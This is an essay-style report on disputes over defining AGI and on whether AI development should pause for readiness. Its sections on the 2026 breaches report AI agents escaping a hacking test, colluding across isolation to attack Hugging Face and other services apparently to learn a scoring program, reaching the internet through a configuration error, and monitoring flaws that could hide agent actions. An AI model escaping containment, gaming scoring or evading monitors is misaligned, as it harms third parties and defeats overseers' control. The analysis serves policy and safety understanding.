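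The dispute continued after Astra's release. In October more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI already existed. By late November a newer version of Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, so tests using the adapter could no longer measure progress.

### One claim under six approaches

Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence alone cannot resolve such disputes, because the rival definitions measure different things. His framework, DAF-AGI, sorts the definitions by what they count as an achievement. He applies it to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra.

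| Approach | What counts | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based | Results on tasks | Yes |
| Capability ontology, such as the Levels of AGI | A place in a classification of abilities | No |
| Psychometric, such as *A Definition of AGI* | A profile across human abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition, such as ARC-AGI | Efficiency at learning new things | No |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Unclear without evidence from the labour market |
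| Deflationary | No single threshold | The approach rejects the question |

The claim sounds stronger than it is. Comparing an AI to "a well-educated adult" suggests that it has the whole range of such a person's abilities, but "many tasks" lets the speaker choose which ones count. GPT-5 could outperform most graduates at mathematics and reading and still remember nothing from the previous day.

DAF-AGI also includes questions about who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it. Huang's statement does badly on these questions because he named no definition or certifier and sells the hardware. A government that dated AGI from his announcement would let a supplier decide when its own product had succeeded. Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to be able to contest and revise such categories, an ability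 he calls *definitional sovereignty*.

He acknowledges that he chose, sorted and scored the definitions himself, and that another reader might group them differently. He also acknowledges that his argument is strongest for systems with jagged profiles. A chess program fails under every approach, while a machine that learned any job as quickly as a person, did it as well and kept its memories would pass under every approach that gives a verdict. Better evidence could therefore eventually end much of the dispute, though not for the systems of 2026.

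### Is AGI an observable milestone?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in 2025 and argued that AGI is not a milestone at all. A general-purpose AI improves gradually and crosses no line that everyone can see. Its effects depend on what people build around it, how they use it and how much control they give it. The race to AGI therefore differs from the Manhattan Project, to which people often compare it. Nobody who saw the first nuclear explosion could doubt that the bomb worked, and within weeks the weapon had changed the course of a war.

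They conclude that an announcement of AGI gives businesses, governments and safety researchers nothing new to act on. People care about AGI because they expect it to transform the economy or threaten human control, but they define it by a system's properties. Those properties do not determine its effects, so people could tell only in retrospect whether a system was transformative.

The market's reaction in the days after Huang's post fits this account. *Fortune* published *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) with a headline about why the market didn't care. The market's indifference is weak evidence about AGI itself, because investors may have disbelieved Huang or been expecting such a model for months, but it is better evidence that the declaration changed little.

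But the lack of a visible line does not rule out rapid change. A small improvement in reliability might let a company remove the person who checks an AI's work. People could notice such a change by tracking, for example, whether agents still need help with long tasks, even if nobody could agree on whether to call it AGI.

### When a contract depends on the word

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the best-known case in which the label "AGI" had consequences. The original AGI clause limited Microsoft's licences and let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been reached. In 2024 the press reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete definition: AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Their objection is sound if the aim is to define intelligence, but a figure that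 an accountant can check has an obvious appeal for two companies dividing money.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the AGI clause in their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once it did. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue, getting the panel's confirmation a year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion.

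This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a declaration of AGI has no implications for businesses, because the contract made billions of dollars depend on one, whether or not the technology had changed the world. The clause supports Aguilera Briones, who expects a fight over who certifies AGI whenever something valuable depends on the certification. Moving the decision from OpenAI's board to a panel was the kind of reform he recommends. But the change did not specify how the panel should choose between a psychometric test, an economic test and a $100 billion threshold, so the experts could have disagreed for the same reasons as everyone else.

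In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves, subject to a cap. When Brockman said in September that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, his opinion no longer affected what the company owed Microsoft. For these payments, the companies did what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests and used a fixed date instead of the arrival of AGI, which nobody could identify.

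In its charter, OpenAI still promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide what counted as AGI, whether the rival qualified and how likely it was to succeed, so a competitor could not rely on the promise and an outsider could hardly show that OpenAI had broken it.

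Safety rules mostly avoid this problem by referring to something narrower than AGI. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity also depended on a definition the company had written, but that definition covered specific abilities that testers could check.

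## Whether development should wait for readiness, 2023–2026

Danger thresholds usually oblige one company to add safeguards to one model. Since 2023 many researchers and public figures have wanted a broader measure, in which developers stop making AI more capable until they and the rest of society are ready for it. Critics reply that society will have time to adapt without a pause, that a pause would help whoever ignored it, or that delay would lead to deaths. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, which provides some evidence about what a pause achieves.

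### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write safety rules that independent experts would audit. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to force them to. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that July.

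The signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable. But they asked for a six-month pause, and nobody could promise that developers would have this confidence by the end of it. No leading company announced a pause. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI may therefore have gone much of the six months without training a more powerful model, but for its own reasons, and no audited safety rules resulted.

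Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left the company in October 2024 and said that neither OpenAI, any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He also distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready in time.

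The difference between being ready and being on track matters for any argument about pace. A hospital that has hired half the nurses for a ward opening next year is not ready, but it may be on track. If society needs five more years to prepare for AGI and developers need three to build it, either the developers have to wait two years or the preparation has to go faster. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that Brundage, who worked on the preparation, called on Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government. OpenAI disbanded his AGI readiness team and moved its members to other teams.

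In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. They included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The ban would cover a much narrower class of systems than the 2023 pause, but it would have no fixed end date.

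### Scientific consensus and public support

To establish a scientific consensus, someone would have to choose the scientists, and the panel would have to agree on a numerical limit for the risk that counts as safe. If 95% of the panel agreed that the chance of a superintelligence killing everyone was below 1%, that would be a broad consensus, but a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a reactor will suffer core damage, an accident that might not kill anyone.

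The scientists would also need evidence about a machine that does not exist yet. They could test weaker systems, but a safeguard that works on those may fail on one that can find its flaws. Aviation and nuclear engineers use a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run using *reinforcement learning* (in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) continues. But OpenAI could not yet make a full safety case even for its existing models. The paper described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to foresee.

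Governments could ask an independent panel to review the evidence every few years, as they do for climate change. Choosing its members would be difficult because people who work at AI companies know most about the newest systems, but many of them own shares that would rise in value if the panel approved further development.

Public support is easier to measure but just as hard to define. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people whom a good safety case might persuade and people who would never agree, so it does not show how close the public is to supporting development. The poll also covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people a superintelligence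 could affect.

A referendum would give a clear answer but might not show "strong" support. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted against, and it never opened. The same margin in favour would have allowed the government to open it, but hardly anyone would have called that support "strong".

### Which problems can wait for better AI

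MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against the view that alignment research is the only preparation worth doing now. On that view, if a superintelligence did what people intended, they could ask it to solve the other problems that AI creates, and if it did not, those problems might no longer matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that does research to fit a century of technological progress into a few years, and they think some of the resulting decisions will have to be made before people can delegate them to a superintelligence.

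Their test for whether people can leave a problem until later amounts to three questions:

| Question | An example where the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Will the problem arrive before AI that can solve it? | Someone uses moderately capable AI to seize control of a government, and then also controls the superintelligence that might have restored the balance |
| Will a chance to act disappear first? | Countries may agree new rules for outer space by about 2027, and the last major treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
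| Can work now make AI's help arrive sooner, improve it or give more people access to it? | Civil servants who handle sensitive material need secure systems, permission and training before they can use the best models |

If all three answers are no, starting now achieves little. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching by hand for new drugs, which helps only until AI can search much faster. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later, though they want a few people to build expertise in it.

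Rivals may lose the chance to agree to share power once they know who will win. Suppose a country can choose between a 20% chance of controlling all the world's resources and a guaranteed 20% share. Both give it 20% on average, but most people value their first million dollars more than their tenth. If the value of resources rises with their square root, and the world has 100 units, the guaranteed 20 units are worth about 4.5, while a 20% chance of all 100 is worth only 2. The country should accept the guaranteed share. But once it has won, it would be giving up 100 units for 20, so it no longer wants the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very difficult.

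The test also gives a clear result for the secure environments in which companies train AI. A later model might design a better environment, but the existing one has to contain that model while it is learning. The test is less useful when nobody can predict the order in which abilities will appear. For example, a ministry might put off retraining displaced workers because it expects an excellent AI tutor by 2030, then find that AI can do the workers' jobs but still cannot teach well.

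MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to slow the fastest period of change, but not necessarily by pausing now. Safety tests before release could slow it, as could a large lead for one group of countries, which could then take more care. They also suggest speeding up some research today, so that fewer easy improvements remain when AI takes over the work. A badly designed pause could have the opposite effect. If available computing power tripled each year during a two-year ban on training, the first model trained afterwards could use nine times as much as the last one before the ban. Companies might buy fewer chips during a ban, which would make the jump smaller.

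They also want decision-makers to agree in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without one, there might never be an obvious moment to act during a series of modest advances. One of the closest published figures to that example is the 26% of research that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, but it measures work done under human supervision, not the labour that Claude replaced.

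### The Millennium Project and a treaty on AGI

New institutions can take years to negotiate, which is a reason to start early under the second question in the table. The Millennium Project, an international network of researchers who study the future, wants governments to begin before AGI exists. In 2025 an expert panel chaired by its head, Jerome Glenn, proposed four measures to former presidents of the UN General Assembly: an observatory to give early warning of AGI, an international system for certifying that AGI is secure, a UN framework convention, and a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

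*Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) summarises an interview in which Glenn described progress towards a UN agreement and quiet moves towards one between the United States and China. He also wants countries to improve their own ability to monitor AI, and to hold exercises to imagine where it may be in one, five or ten years. He argues that signs of superintelligence have already emerged, so little time may remain. Whether they have depends on his standard for superintelligence. No system of 2026 outperforms people at every cognitive task, but the argument for starting early does not require one.

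A treaty limiting AI development could be slow to take effect. Diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but 44 named countries must ratify it before it takes effect, and almost 30 years later several had not. Requiring every important country to ratify an AI treaty can give each of them a veto, but going ahead without them would leave out the developers that matter most. Inspectors would also have to check compliance. They can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they cannot tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

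### The case against waiting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society has more time to prepare than the speed of AI research suggests. After researchers invent a method, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work. These steps took decades with electricity. As workers and businesses adapt, some move into tasks that machines do not yet do. Regulators can learn from problems in a few hospitals or banks before a whole industry depends on the technology.

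Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. Even a very capable program cannot move a bank's money without access to the payment system. They therefore see no critical level of capability at which human control must end. They would focus on resilience, meaning the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, rather than on restricting advanced AI to a few organizations. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and that a flaw in one of the few permitted systems could affect everyone.

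Their argument is convincing for jobs and most public services, where large-scale harm requires large-scale adoption. But slow adoption is not always careful. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a program meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before an independent study in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Some harms also require hardly any adoption, since one criminal group with one capable model can attack a hospital even if no other hospital or business has changed how it works.

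Competition is a different objection, because it applies even to people who would like to slow down. How serious it is depends on what the rivals want. Two companies that would each stop as long as the other did mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. If each would rather get ahead while the other waited, someone also has to punish cheating. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that rules in one country could give an advantage to countries without them.

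Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the winner of an AI race between the United States and China would keep its lead for long, because hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build AI and their knowledge spreads. If they are right, a country loses little by developing the technology a few months late. But the spread of knowledge also means that a pause in one country would not stop another from developing it.

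Delaying AI development also harms the people it would have helped. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a vaccine that halved those deaths would save about 300,000 lives a year. If pausing AI for a year delayed the vaccine by a year, about 300,000 more people would die. If clinical trials and factories caused most of the wait, the same pause might delay the vaccine by only a month, and about 25,000 more people would die. Doctors could also keep using existing models during a pause on training new ones.

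If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average (8 billion ÷ 10,000), more than even the higher estimate of deaths from the delay. But nobody knows whether the reduction would be one in 10,000, one in ten million or nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety, so some of the wealth from AI could reduce the danger if it arrived before the worst risks.

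### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

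The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In its technical report, published six weeks after the attack, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of a test. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of some of this activity months later. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian press account, mentions that OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by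 its agents.

These breaches are strong evidence that the two companies were not ready to test their most capable hacking models. The companies could not keep the models inside the test or quickly notice when they got out, which is close to what Norbert Wiener feared in 1960. The breaches are much weaker evidence about whether schools, courts or employers are ready for AI, and they do not settle whether the models were AGI.

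They also show a gap in the diffusion argument, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and did harm without any customer adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the agents succeeded because of the access they had, and that better isolation was the right remedy. But a company has to install that isolation before it trains the model, which is a limited form of waiting for readiness.

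### What the pauses changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its isolation and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

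On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and this time had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped isolation, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

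The September pause ended on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had decided for itself that it was ready. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported flaws found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

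The tests also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so most users went without the fix for about eight months. A pause at OpenAI could have fixed that only if someone had used the time to find the flaw and someone else had then distributed the update.

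OpenAI paused twice within three months and accepted what it called great cost and delays, which weakens the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But one pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, far less than the six months campaigners wanted in 2023, and a company risks little by pausing if it can catch up in two weeks. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, yet evaluators were testing GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

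The lasting change is in how OpenAI trains its models. In November, OpenAI said it considered training frontier models without live internet access responsible, and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to release. These reviews make progress depend on readiness, but only OpenAI's readiness to control its own models.

### Promises to set the pace

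On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk agreed with Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

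Amodei and Altman agreed that companies should control the pace, but their shared commitment covered only evaluators. A company can host an evaluator and still train its next model as fast as before. To coordinate the pace, companies would have to decide what to limit, such as computing or the number of releases, and let rivals or a government check compliance. Competitors who agreed to release products more slowly might also break competition law unless a government allowed it.

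The American government chose a voluntary arrangement that no court can enforce. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not imply that anyone has built a superintelligence in the usual sense. The Associated Press reported that Trump described the accord as an agreement for the companies to "self-police". On the day of the signing, he also promised never to "stifle" AI.

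An external auditor could have checked whether OpenAI repaired the flaws that METR and Redwood found, but the accord would give nobody the power to stop the training even if the auditor found them unrepaired. The accord shows that the six companies accept outside scrutiny in principle. It meets neither condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, since the accord's signatories established no scientific consensus and did not ask the public.

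### The United States and China

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI".

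In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings but warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Sharing tests could help each country judge whether the other's models are dangerous. It would also be much easier than agreeing to slow down, because neither country would have to give up a lead.

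Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed any global regulation that might restrict AI. Days earlier, the US had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

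AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific understanding between the two leaders, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" could describe an officer who studies one target for an hour or an officer who approves 200 in that time, so the agreement will restrain very little until the two governments define the word.

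When the leaders met in Shenzhen, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, presumably including which incidents to report and how soon. A short time limit would be hard to meet. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to identify its own agents, so if the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing before then.
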